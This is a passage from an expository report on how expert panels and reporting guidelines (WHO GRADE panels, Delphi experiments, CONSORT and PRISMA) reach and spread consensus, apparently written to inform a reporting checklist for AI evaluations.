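For severe and critical illness, the leaders of two meta-analyses both rated the evidence as moderate but gave different main reasons for lowering the rating. The panel used a third assessment, by its own methodologists. GRADE requires reviewers to state their reasons, which lets others challenge them, but the rating is still a judgement.

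### From certainty to a recommendation

A panel has to choose a direction, for or against the treatment, and a strength, strong or conditional (WHO's usual word for weak). A strong recommendation for a treatment implies that most patients would want it and that governments can usually adopt it as policy. A conditional one implies that many patients would reasonably refuse the treatment and that policy-makers should debate the policy before adopting it.

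To show how it got from the evidence to its choice, the panel fills in an evidence-to-decision table, which records a judgement on each factor. The WHO panel's reasoning on severe and critical COVID-19 fits into one like this:

| Factor | What the panel concluded |
|---|---|
| Benefits | Corticosteroids probably prevent 67 to 87 deaths per 1,000 patients and reduce the need for ventilators |
| Harms | They probably cause 46 more cases of high blood sugar per 1,000, a minor harm compared with the deaths prevented |
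| Certainty | Moderate for deaths |
| Values | All or almost all fully informed patients would choose treatment |
| Cost and equity | The drugs are cheap, and 95% of countries list dexamethasone and prednisolone as essential medicines |
| Feasibility and acceptability | Staff can easily give a course of 7 to 10 days, and doctors know the drugs well |

The figure for blood sugar came from patients with other illnesses, because the COVID-19 trials had reported little about harms. The methodologists added it between the panel's two meetings. A panel can therefore ask for more evidence partway through, which is harder in a survey where people rate a fixed list.

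The row on values had the weakest support. The panel had no survey of what patients wanted, so its members had to imagine the preferences of COVID-19 patients around the world, with help from the two survivors and their own experience with patients. The WHO handbook allows this but warns that panel members find it very difficult to describe other people's priorities accurately. WHO's later guideline on obesity drugs had people with obesity on its panel and, according to WHO's summary, also drew on a synthesis of qualitative studies of values, acceptability and equity.

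The obesity guideline for GLP-1 drugs also shows how factors other than efficacy can weaken a recommendation. WHO considered it evident that the drugs worked. It made only a conditional recommendation because of limited long-term data, high prices, unprepared health systems and possible effects on equity, according to *WHO issues global guideline on the use of GLP-1 medicines*, a notice from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. AJMC (2025), a US managed-care journal, reported that the certainty of the evidence ranged from moderate to low. The corticosteroid panel also had moderate certainty, but its drugs were cheap and familiar, and could prevent deaths within a month.

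### The vote

WHO wants panels to reach recommendations by consensus. Before the first meeting, the steering group must plan how the panel will decide and what it will do if it cannot agree. If members strongly disagree about the direction and strength of a recommendation, WHO's handbook advises making that recommendation conditional.

The handbook does not give a single percentage for the fallback vote, so practice varies within WHO. WHO's *Introduction to guidelines*, a set of slides from a regional office, defines consensus as general agreement and suggests a two-thirds majority where a panel can't reach it. The corticosteroid panel agreed before its discussions started that a simple majority would decide the direction of a recommendation and that a strong recommendation would need 80%.

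The panel agreed by consensus to suggest not giving corticosteroids to patients with non-severe illness. For severe and critical illness, it could not agree on how strong the recommendation should be, so it voted. Nineteen of the 23 members (83%) chose a strong recommendation. The other four preferred a conditional one because they had doubts about which patients the main trial had excluded and how well the trials had recorded harms. Under the panel's rule, a strong recommendation needed at least 19 votes, whereas a two-thirds rule would have required 16. If one more member had voted against it, the share would have fallen to 78%, and WHO would have issued a conditional recommendation on the same evidence.

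### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, so a panel can, and sometimes should, make a strong recommendation on weak evidence. *GRADE guidelines: 15* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, who is bleeding inside the skull. The evidence for giving vitamin K or plasma to restore clotting is low-quality, but the patient may die without treatment, and few doctors would wait for a trial.

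The GRADE guidance generally discourages strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence but allows five exceptions. One covers life-threatening emergencies, and others concern avoiding harm. For example, a panel may strongly advise against a treatment whose benefit is doubtful when good evidence shows that it is harmful or very expensive. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for software that guideline panels use, describes the exceptions as cases where the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong.

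WHO panels have often made strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* covers all 116 guidelines that WHO issued from 2007 to 2012, of which 43 used GRADE to rate both certainty and strength. Those 43 contained 456 recommendations, and 289 of them (63%) were strong. Of the strong recommendations, 55% relied on evidence of low certainty (95) or very low certainty (65). Yet WHO's 2014 handbook describes strong recommendations as "uncommon," on the grounds that the balance of benefits and harms is rarely certain.

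These figures do not show that the 160 recommendations were wrong, and some may have met one of the exceptions. But *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, a follow-up study, found that they were often inconsistent with the GRADE guidance. Researchers then interviewed panel members to find out why and, as the title of *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016) indicates, found several reasons. Under the handbook's definitions, a strong recommendation can become policy, while a conditional one calls for further debate, so a panel that wants governments to act has an incentive to choose "strong" whatever the evidence. WHO has since added a chapter on the problem to the online edition of the WHO handbook.

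The count is old and comes from one organization, but it is a useful warning about borrowing GRADE. GRADE requires panels to print the certainty of the evidence beside their advice. This can't stop them from giving stronger advice than the evidence supports, but it lets outsiders count how often they do.

### How long it takes, and what living guidelines changed

WHO estimates that a new systematic review takes six months to more than a year. A guideline with a narrow scope takes at least 9 to 12 months, and one that needs many new reviews can take two or three years. In a public health emergency, WHO can issue rapid advice in one to three months by asking fewer questions and simplifying the review. It warns that this raises the risk of bias and that little is known about how rapid reviews compare with standard ones.

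The corticosteroid guideline took just over ten weeks. RECOVERY's investigators released their preliminary report on 22 June 2020, the panel reviewed the evidence on 17 July, and WHO published its recommendations on 2 September. Much of the time was saved because trial investigators shared their data before publication. Lamontagne, Agoritsas and colleagues report in *A living WHO guideline on drugs for the treatment and prevention* that the panel received the pooled data immediately, so WHO could publish its guidance on the same day as the meta-analysis and three of the trials. Usually, a review team waits for journals to publish the trials, and the panel waits for the review. To work this fast, AI evaluators would need developers to share test results before publishing them.

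The document was also the first version of a living guideline, which its developers update as evidence arrives instead of rewriting it every few years. The panel stays in place between versions. A review team regularly updates a network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has tested against each other. When a new trial appears, the organizers judge whether it could alter a recommendation. If so, the panel reconsiders only the affected part of the guideline. The MetCOVID trial appeared in August 2020, after the panel had met but before the guideline was published, and the panel decided that it did not change the recommendations.

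SOLIDARITY, a large WHO trial, had more effect. Its investigators posted results on 15 October 2020 and published them in a journal on 1 December. WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2021) records that the panel then recommended strongly against hydroxychloroquine and the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir. The earlier advice on corticosteroids did not change. By the time of *Therapeutics for COVID-19*, a later account of the project, the guideline had gone through 14 versions and covered 15 treatments. The organizers had also begun to poll panel members formally on which effects they thought patients cared about. The polls made the members' assumptions about values visible but could not replace asking patients.

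Frequent updating has drawbacks. Someone has to watch the literature continuously, panel members have to remain available, and anyone citing the guideline has to specify the version. It also gives a panel more chances to react to an early result that later trials contradict. That did not happen with corticosteroids. A 2025 review, *Glucocorticoid Treatment in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, reports that WHO still strongly recommends them for severe and critical COVID-19 in its latest update. But the panel had an unusually large trial, and a fast panel with only small or conflicting studies would have much less protection against error.

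## Experiments on structured group judgement

The CONSORT organizers surveyed about 300 people anonymously and then let a meeting of 30 overrule the result. Anyone copying this process would want to know whether either stage improves a group's answers. Agreement isn't enough to show improvement, because people who see one another's ratings may move closer together without learning anything. The most informative experiments therefore used questions whose answers the experimenters knew or could look up a few months later.

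### The bombing estimate

In the first Delphi study, which RAND finished in 1951 and kept secret for ten years, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. There was no known answer to check their estimates against. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first estimates ran from 50 bombs to 5,000, and after several rounds of questionnaires the range narrowed to 167 to 360, according to *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, a history column on the German technology news site heise online.

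Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, presented the method as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. In their experiment, the highest estimate was at first 100 times the lowest, and by the end it was about twice the lowest. This narrowing is not evidence of reliability, because nobody knew the right number and the panel might have converged on a wrong one.

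The procedure also pushed people towards the middle. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967, the same Olaf Helmer) describes how the organizers invited anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend it or reconsider. Panellists inside the middle half did not have to defend their answers, even if they were wrong.

### Almanac questions and forecasts

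*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported experiments with 14 groups of students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students estimated quantities the experimenters had looked up, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, they saw their group's median answer and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. The students knew very little about the quantities, and first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

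In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971), Dalkey and Brown repeated the exercise with forecasts. They divided 151 students into eight groups and asked about economic, political and demographic events up to six months away. They later obtained usable answers to 32 of the 40 questions. The table shows how the group medians changed between the first and second rounds, including in two trials where students reconsidered their answers without seeing anyone else's.

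| What students did before round two | Median got closer to the truth | No change | Median got further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the group's answers (almanac questions) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Saw the group's answers (forecasts) | 45 | 69 | 14 |
| Waited 24 hours, saw nothing (almanac questions) | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Waited half an hour, saw nothing (almanac questions) | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Feedback improved the answers more often than it made them worse, but reconsidering without feedback did not. The improvement was small. In the forecasting groups that gave single-number estimates, the median was off by an average factor of about 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 after.

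The spread of answers shrank much more than the error did. To see how this can happen, suppose five people guess 10, 20, 40, 90 and 200, and the truth is 70. The median is 40. If everyone moves halfway towards it, the guesses become 25, 30, 40, 65 and 120. The range has halved, but the median is still 40, so its error is the same. The median changes only if someone crosses it, as it would if the person who guessed 20 remembered something useful and switched to 60.

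Some of Dalkey's students did cross the median, more often than not in the right direction. He found that how far students moved depended on their distance from the group's median and, less strongly, on their distance from the truth. Students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them, so when the others moved towards the group, the average moved towards the more accurate answers. This accounts for part of the gain, but Dalkey could not fully explain the rest.

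He concluded that the answers had converged too much, and the forecasting results supported this. Dalkey and Brown divided each group's error by the spread of its answers. The ratio rose between rounds on 29 of the 32 questions, by a median factor of 1.8. A reader who takes a narrow final spread as a sign of accuracy will therefore be overconfident.

First-round agreement is a better guide to accuracy than last-round agreement, since nobody has yet seen the other answers. In the forecasting experiment, the correlation between first-round spread and error was 0.63, so groups that disagreed more at the start tended to be further off. The groups' average rating of their own competence on a question was about as informative. Individual self-ratings were less useful. In Dalkey's almanac experiments, the students who rated themselves as more competent did no better than the whole group. An organizer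 who publishes only the last round of a Delphi survey therefore leaves out the more informative ratings.

### Does talking help?

Dalkey thought that open discussion suffers from dominant speakers, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform. He tested this in two small experiments. In one, ten graduate students answered 20 questions, half by discussion in groups of five and half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's agreed answer on seven, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other, 23 people first had one round of anonymous feedback, which improved eight medians and worsened four. They then talked in groups of two or three and answered again, which improved nine medians and worsened eight.

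Dalkey also cited Campbell's study of economic forecasts, in which Delphi groups did better on 13 of 16 indices and groups free to use any method did better on two. Dalkey inferred that discussion makes estimates worse more often than not. His own two experiments are too small to establish that, though they show no benefit from discussion. The participants were also students exchanging guesses about topics such as telephones and suicides, who had much less to tell one another than trial statisticians would in a meeting.

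### Averages, reasons and facts

A panellist who sees only the group's average learns where the others stand but not why, and can do little except move towards it or stay put. A reason can show that the majority has overlooked something, and can move the group away from its median as easily as towards it. In principle, panels that exchange reasons should therefore be able to correct a shared mistake, which is hard to do with figures alone.

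Dalkey found no such benefit from sharing reasons. In one experiment, students whose second answers still lay outside the middle half of the first round's answers wrote down their reasons, and the experimenters summarized these for the whole group before a third round. A comparison group also wrote reasons, but nobody saw them. The group that shared reasons did not improve more than the comparison group. Students also submitted reasons in the experiment that compared questionnaires with discussion, and their answers were most accurate in round two and got worse afterwards.

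A likely explanation is that the reasons contained little information. A student who explains a guess about African telephones is mostly guessing again. Dalkey warned that his experiments had fed back only opinions, and that hard information might have a different effect. A later RAND series, which Dalkey and Brown summarize, suggests that he was right to be cautious. Across 80 almanac questions, the average error fell from a factor of about 3.6 to 2.2 in groups that received an additional fact before their second answer, but only from 3.3 to 3.1 in comparison groups.

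That is a far larger improvement than feedback alone produced in any of these series, and it supports reviewing the evidence before the vote, as WHO's guideline panels do. It also suggests asking panellists for evidence as well as opinions. If a tester tells an AI evaluation panel only that undisclosed prompts are "obviously essential" to report, the others learn how strongly the tester feels, but they could weigh the claim itself if the tester added that changing the prompt moved a benchmark score by 12 points.

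### Sackman's critique and the later comparisons

RAND also published the best-known attack on the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi by the professional standards for psychological tests and social experiments, and concluded that it was unreliable and "scientifically unvalidated." He objected that organizers chose experts by criteria nobody could replicate, used untested questionnaires, and presented raw opinion as if it were systematic prediction. He also cited evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from lay people's. He wanted Delphi replaced with more rigorous questionnaires and experiments, except perhaps as an informal exercise to stimulate ideas.

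Helmer called Sackman's critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, and in 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses. Sackman had a point about the experts and the questionnaires, and medical reviewers made a similar complaint about panel selection decades later. But an organizer rarely has a validated psychological test to use instead, so it is more useful to compare Delphi with the practical alternatives, a committee meeting or a single survey.

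Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, collected the experiments that had made such comparisons:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining individual answers statistically, without feedback | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. An organizer who wants accuracy therefore has some reason to prefer Delphi to an unstructured meeting, but little reason to prefer it to another structured procedure, such as the nominal group technique.

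Counting how many studies each method won leaves out how large the improvements were. For example, Dalkey and Brown's forecasts would count as a success for Delphi, with an error reduction of about 4%. Rowe and Wright also caution that the laboratory version of Delphi differs from the original in important ways, which makes the results hard to generalize. In an introduction to their paper, Armstrong (1999) added that there were few validation studies and that they often didn't report the experimental conditions, so nobody could tell which features of Delphi improved accuracy.

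### Would another panel agree?

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can still compare one panel's judgements with another's. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) did this in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, which tested the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a modified Delphi for deciding when a medical procedure is justified. Panellists rate a long list of patient scenarios, meet to discuss their disagreements, and rate the list again, but they don't have to agree. Shekelle and colleagues ran three panels of nine experts in parallel, on operations to restore blood flow to the heart and on hysterectomy.

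Researchers usually measure agreement between panels with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two panels each judge 1,000 operations and call 100 of them inappropriate, but only 55 are on both lists, so each panel approves 45 of the operations that the other rejects. The panels agree on 91% of the operations. They would have agreed on 82% by chance, because each approves 90% of them, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

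Studies of the appropriateness method have found kappas of 0.52 to 0.83 between separate panels judging coronary bypass surgery and hysterectomy, which is moderate to very good agreement by the usual labels. At the lower end, an operation that one panel calls inappropriate might have been judged differently by another nine people.

Researchers have also tried the method entirely by mail, without the meeting. Agreement between the mail version and the usual one, measured by kappa, was 0.57 for detecting overuse of heart operations, 0.76 for detecting their underuse and 0.70 for detecting overuse of hysterectomy. These values fall within the range for separate panels that all held meetings, so leaving out the meeting may matter no more than choosing different panellists. Panels using the two versions reached opposite judgements, one rating an operation appropriate and the other inappropriate,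 in none of the heart cases and only three of 636 hysterectomies.

A panel's make-up can shift its ratings in a predictable direction. Ayanian (1998) surveyed practising doctors about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, for patients after a heart attack. For uncomplicated cases, doctors at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery rated angiography as more appropriate than doctors at other hospitals. Doctors in New York and those employed by health maintenance organizations, which combine insurance and care, rated it as less appropriate. The survey can't show whether the first group favoured a procedure that brought their hospitals work or knew more about its benefits.

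The surveyed doctors still agreed with an expert panel on most cases, so who sits on the panel matters most for borderline cases. The same is probably true of checklist items that finish close to their consensus threshold.

### An AI model on the panel

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) tested whether a language model could take part in a consensus exercise. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in three phases.

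The researchers first asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published consensus documents on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and high blood pressure, using only public sources from before each panel's work. Their results section says Gemini fully matched 38 of 40 conclusions, or 95%, but their discussion section gives 84% of 32 items for the same test, and they do not explain the difference. Restricting the sources also can't remove what a model learned in training. The six documents date from 2012 to 2024, so Gemini may have seen the published conclusions, or later articles that repeated them.

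In the second phase, six sleep specialists and Gemini separately answered 20 questions on chronic insomnia. Gemini's rating fell on the same side as the specialists' majority on 19 of them. The exception was a newer class of sleeping drugs, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about long-term data and limits on prescribing. Gemini's answers cited evidence and general principles, but never practical experience, feasibility or the stage of a patient's treatment. The questions came from one of the six documents in the first phase, so earlier exposure to that document could have helped Gemini here too.

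In the third phase, the researchers formed two panels of six senior coaches and academics, one on endurance running and one on strength and mixed training. Gemini answered the same questionnaires as an independent respondent. The endurance panel reached some form of consensus on 132 of 143 items (92%). The strength panel's totals imply consensus on all 159 items, although the text mentions a few that did not reach it.

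These figures depend on a generous definition. Only 60 of the 159 strength items had what Speed and Metwally call strong consensus, with at least 75% of panellists on one side and clearly shared reasons. For another 94, the ratings varied, but the facilitator judged that the panellists' explanations were compatible once the conditions were spelled out. That can be a sensible way to record a judgement such as "yes, for beginners," but it gives one person a great deal of power. The same facilitator developed the questionnaires with Gemini's help, classified everyone's reasoning and decided how closely Gemini agreed with the experts.

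The study had no comparison panel working without Gemini, so it can't show that the model improved the result or saved anyone time. The third phase also had only one round, without the feedback that defines a Delphi. Google funded the work and employed both researchers. Speed and Metwally acknowledge the small panels and recommend repeating the test with several facilitators. The design problems would remain even with a later model, which may well supply the practical reasoning that Gemini lacked.

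Even a flawless version would have measured only whether an AI model agrees with experts, not whether either is right. An AI evaluation panel would face a further difficulty because the model might come from a developer whose reports the checklist would govern.

### Questions without a true answer

The RAND experiments could score a group's median answer because the questions had known answers, such as the number of telephones in Africa. There is no known answer to check against when a group judges whether a model report should state the number of test runs. Dalkey saw this problem in 1969, when organizations were already using Delphi to set objectives. He suggested three signs that a group's value judgements have some substance: individual answers cluster instead of scattering, they converge after feedback, and two similar groups reach similar conclusions.

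His own evidence weakens the second sign, since his students converged further than their accuracy justified. He also noted some evidence that people hardly converge when they are stating personal values. The third sign is harder to meet, but a large checklist project could test it with little extra work. CONSORT's organizers could have split the 317 people in their first survey round at random into two panels of more than 150, shown each panel only its own results, and checked whether both chose the same items.

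If the halves matched, readers would know that the list did not depend on which volunteers landed in which panel, but not whether a different mix of volunteers would have produced the same list, because a random split gives both halves about the same proportion of statisticians. For an almanac question, an organizer can hope that different people's errors will cancel out. But when developers and outside testers disagree about whether a report should disclose a damaging detail, neither group is necessarily making an error. They may want different things from the report, and the average of their votes then depends on how many of each the organizer invited.

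## How CONSORT and PRISMA spread

A panel can draft a sensible checklist that hardly anyone uses. Altman and Simera (2015) write in *A history of the evolution of guidelines for reporting medical research* that guidelines from 1989 and 1990 for reporting trials had "very little impact." CONSORT did much better, with endorsements from more than 600 journals and over 12,000 citations of its main papers, according to *Evaluating the online impact of reporting guidelines for randomised trial reports*.

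Altman and Simera give several reasons for this success. Editors belonged to the CONSORT group, prominent journals published the checklist, and the group kept it to essentials and updated it. Both helped to found the EQUATOR Network, and Altman also helped to lead CONSORT, so they knew the history well but had a stake in it. Their reasons all fit CONSORT, but some guidelines with the same advantages did not spread, so it is harder to say which reasons mattered.

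### Two proposals become one

In 1993, a group of researchers and editors met to design a scale for scoring the quality of randomised trials. Early in the meeting, Tom Chalmers, a pioneer of such trials, argued that poor reporting was undermining any attempt to assess them. Moher and Chan recall in their blog post *The CONSORT 2025 statement* that the group then turned to improving the reports themselves. Its list, SORT (Standards of Reporting Trials), came out in December 1994. That month, another group of researchers and editors, the Asilomar Working Group, published its own list.

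The two lists overlapped but had different emphases. SORT also required a rigid format for trial reports. *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) reports that this format failed when an editor and some authors tried it. CONSORT's developers have since let authors put the required information anywhere in the article.

Drummond Rennie, deputy editor of *JAMA*, called in 1995 for the SORT and Asilomar groups to combine their lists. Representatives of both met in Chicago and produced the first CONSORT statement, *Improving the quality of reporting of randomized controlled trials* (Begg, Cho and colleagues, 1996), which *JAMA* published on 28 August 1996. Rennie and Richard Horton of *The Lancet* were co-authors. Both groups had presented their lists as proposals, and neither list had had time to gain many users, which presumably made them easier to give up.

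Within ten days, Altman (1996) announced in *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials* that three leading journals, the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, were adopting CONSORT. From 1 January 1997, authors sending a trial to the *BMJ* had to include a completed checklist giving the page where they dealt with each item. Editors would use the checklist and pass it to the peer reviewers. Authors could no longer just call a trial "randomised", because the checklist required them to report how it was done.

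The *New England Journal of Medicine* did not formally adopt CONSORT, and Moher, Jones and Lepage (2001) later used the journal as a comparison when they studied the checklist's effects. Even so, the early commitments are the best clue in the record to how CONSORT got started, because the explanatory paper, most of the extensions and EQUATOR all came later.

### Thirty years of revisions

| Version | Items | Where it appeared | Journal support at about that time |
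|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 21 | *JAMA* | *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and some others |
| 2001 | 22 | *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 22% of journals in a 2003 survey |
| 2010 | 25 | At least nine journals | More than 400 journals |
| 2025 | 30 | Five journals | More than 600 journals by 2022 |

Altman suggested in 1996 that some items needed a fuller explanation, and the group published its first explanatory paper with the next version, in 2001. *The CONSORT Statement* (Moher, Schulz and Altman, 2001) reports that the three journals that published the 2001 version waived copyright, and that CONSORT was available in six languages. Editors from all three journals contributed to that version.

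The group also fixed problems that came up when people used the form. The 2001 version had a single column for page numbers, as some journals had asked. But authors could enter a page number for a two-part item even when they had reported only one part, so the group split such items in the 2010 version. It kept most of the old numbering because other guidelines referred to CONSORT's items by number.

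In the *Trials* copy of the 2010 CONSORT statement, Schulz names the journals that were to publish it. Journals that had supported the previous version counted as supporters of the new one unless they objected. This was convenient, but it means the number of supporters can grow while some have forgotten they signed up.

Editors were still involved in 2025, making up 47 of the 317 people in the first round of the Delphi survey. Staff of *The BMJ* and *JAMA Network Open* also helped write the statement. Hopewell and colleagues strongly recommend that authors submit a completed checklist with their manuscript, but only a journal can require one.

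### From QUOROM to PRISMA

In October 1996, less than two months after CONSORT came out, a group met to begin work on a similar list for meta-analyses of randomised trials. The result was QUOROM (Quality of Reporting of Meta-analyses), which *The Lancet* published in 1999. PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses) replaced it in 2009.

PRISMA had a wider scope, since a systematic review need not contain a meta-analysis. It also came with a long explanatory paper. Several journals published PRISMA simultaneously, and *Preliminary guideline for reporting bibliometric reviews of the biomedical literature (BIBLIO)* gives the number as six. When the developers revised PRISMA again in 2020, they added a condensed explanation of each item, as CONSORT's organizers later did.

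QUOROM and PRISMA cover much the same subject, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of PRISMA's better launch, because the scope, the name, the explanatory paper and the number of journals all changed together. Researchers were also publishing far more systematic reviews by 2009, and each new review could cite PRISMA.

Journals did not adopt PRISMA at once, either. *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?*, a 2012 survey, found 19 journals that named guidelines in their instructions to reviewers. All 19 named CONSORT, four named PRISMA, and four named QUOROM, which PRISMA had replaced three years earlier.

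### Guidelines with the same advantages

Publication in several journals at once is the easiest of the proposed causes to check. Shanahan (2016), in *Auto-correlation of journal impact factor for consensus research reporting statements*, looked through 280 guidelines in EQUATOR's library and found only 13 with three or more publications. He analysed nine that had appeared simultaneously. These are the seven that came out by 2011, with citations as of July 2015:

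| Guideline | Subject | Year | Journals | Median citations per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | Systematic reviews | 2009 | 7 | 962 |
| STROBE | Observational studies | 2007 | 10 | 150 |
| CONSORT | Randomised trials | 2010 | 12 | 134 |
| STREGA | Genetic association studies | 2009 | 8 | 50 |
| STARD | Diagnostic accuracy studies | 2003 | 15 | 39 |
| REFLECT | Livestock trials | 2010 | 5 | 12 |
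| GRIPS | Genetic risk prediction studies | 2011 | 11 | 5 |

GRIPS appeared in more journals than PRISMA, yet its most-cited copy had 25 citations, while PRISMA's had 2,941. Some of that gap reflects the sizes of the two fields, but publishing a guideline in many journals at once is not enough to make it popular.

A guideline may not need to be published in several journals at once to spread. The first version of ARRIVE, a guideline for animal experiments, had one definitive text, which other journals reprinted. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert, 2024) compared four guidelines' lists of endorsing journals. ARRIVE's is the longest, and its website now lists 1,047 journals. Publishing a guideline doesn't commit a journal to using it. The paper found five journals that had published CARE, a guideline for reports of individual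 patients, and only one of them mentioned it in its instructions to authors.

Shanahan's main finding was that copies of the same text usually had more citations in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's articles. This does not show that publishing in prestigious journals brought the guidelines more users, because someone who has already decided to follow PRISMA may cite the copy in the best-known journal.

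MOOSE, a guideline for meta-analyses of observational studies, had most of CONSORT's other advantages. Its developers met in 1997 and published it in *JAMA* in 2000, with Rennie and David Moher as co-authors. Yet *The relationship between endorsing reporting guidelines or trial registration* found that only nine of 188 surgical journals endorsed MOOSE, while 94 endorsed CONSORT and 66 endorsed PRISMA. So a famous journal and an influential editor did not guarantee wide endorsement. Perhaps PRISMA overlapped with MOOSE so much that editors saw no need for both. In the 2012 survey of instructions to reviewers, however, six of the 19 journals named MOOSE and four named PRISMA.

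CONSORT's flow diagram shows how many people entered a trial, how many dropped out and how many the researchers analysed. Few trial reports had one before 1996, and Altman and Simera call it the most widely adopted of CONSORT's recommendations, though published diagrams often lack some of the required numbers. Its wide adoption is a good sign that CONSORT changed what authors did. Authors may well have found a picture easier to copy than a list, but this evidence doesn't show that the diagram helped CONSORT to spread.

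The extensions seem to be more a result of CONSORT's success than a cause of it, since few people would adapt a checklist that nobody used. Hopewell and colleagues cite 19 extensions, some for designs such as crossover trials and others for subjects such as harms. In the 2012 survey, two of the 19 journals mentioned the extension for abstracts, two mentioned the one for non-drug treatments, and none mentioned any other. Still, the extensions may have kept some researchers whose trials did not fit the standard form from abandoning CONSORT. Translations may also have followed CONSORT's success, since people are more likely to translate a document that already has readers.

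### What EQUATOR could have added

EQUATOR began in March 2006 with one year of British health service funding, according to EQUATOR Network's *History*. Its founders wanted to promote the use of reporting guidelines because trial reports were still poor even though CONSORT was available. They launched the network formally in June 2008, with an online library, training courses and help for people developing guidelines. By September 2015, about 22,000 people a month were using the library.

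CONSORT was already well established when EQUATOR launched. Wang and colleagues cite surveys in which 22% of journals endorsed CONSORT in 2003, 36% in 2007 and 43% in 2014. Endorsement rose 14 percentage points in the four years before the launch and seven points in the seven years after it. The most willing journals probably joined first, so the slowdown doesn't prove that EQUATOR had little effect. But EQUATOR can't have caused the early growth. It may have done more for lesser-known guidelines, which authors would otherwise struggle to find.

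### The rule on registering trials

Journal editors went much further in 2004, when they made public registration before a trial began a condition of publishing it. Companies and researchers could leave trials with disappointing results unpublished, and outsiders might never learn that those trials had taken place. A public register shows that a trial exists whether or not anyone publishes the results. *The ICMJE and URM* notes that people had been arguing for this kind of openness for more than thirty years.

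In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its member journals would require trial registration. Researchers who started recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 had to register the trial before enrolling the first patient. Those with trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. The editors also said they would reject registrations with blank or uninformative fields, according to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*.

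Bhatt (2008) writes in *Registration of clinical trials* that drug companies and researchers resisted at first, fearing extra work and harm to competition, but that the eventual response was "overwhelming." The timing of registrations strongly suggests that the editors were responsible. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese register, found a peak in new registrations around the September 2005 deadline, and an earlier analysis had found a similar peak in the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov.

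Monthly registrations in Japan then fell below 40 and stayed there for about two and a half years. Some fall was to be expected, because researchers had registered a backlog of existing trials to meet the deadline. From April 2007, researchers applying for certain government grants in Japan also had to register their trials, but monthly registrations did not start to rise until mid-2008.

Compliance was never complete. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* describes a "massive increase" in registration after the rule, but also cites a 2009 study in which 28% of trials in ten leading journals were unregistered. In a broader sample from Medline, the figure was 39%. The editors also had help from WHO, which supported registration and set up a portal for searching the registers, and from many countries that changed their laws.

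Still, registration became normal within a few years, while a 2014 survey found that fewer than half of journals endorsed CONSORT 18 years after it appeared. The number of journals involved does not fully explain the difference, since similar shares of the sample of 188 surgical journals asked for trial registration (54%) and endorsed CONSORT (50%).

A likelier explanation is that researchers have to decide whether to register a trial before it starts, when they don't yet know which journal will accept their paper. They have to register to keep the ICMJE journals open to them, so a rule at some journals can affect trials published in others. Authors can leave a CONSORT checklist until a journal asks for it, and can try elsewhere if they dislike the request. Editors can also check a registration number in a minute, but they or someone else must read the paper to see whether a checklist is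 accurate.

The rule later changed CONSORT. In 2001, the CONSORT group considered a registration number desirable but not essential. It added an item on registration in 2010, explaining that there was evidence of the need for registration and that editors' requirements had improved compliance.

### What endorsement amounts to

Most figures for CONSORT's adoption are counts of journals that endorse it. Endorsement can range from a name on a website to a rule that editors enforce.

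Wang and colleagues read the author instructions of 559 biomedical journals from 11 publishers. CONSORT appeared in 287 of them (51%) and PRISMA in 250 (45%). Some of these also referred to the checklist itself, 218 for CONSORT and 139 for PRISMA. At most that many journals asked for a completed checklist, since some only recommend it.

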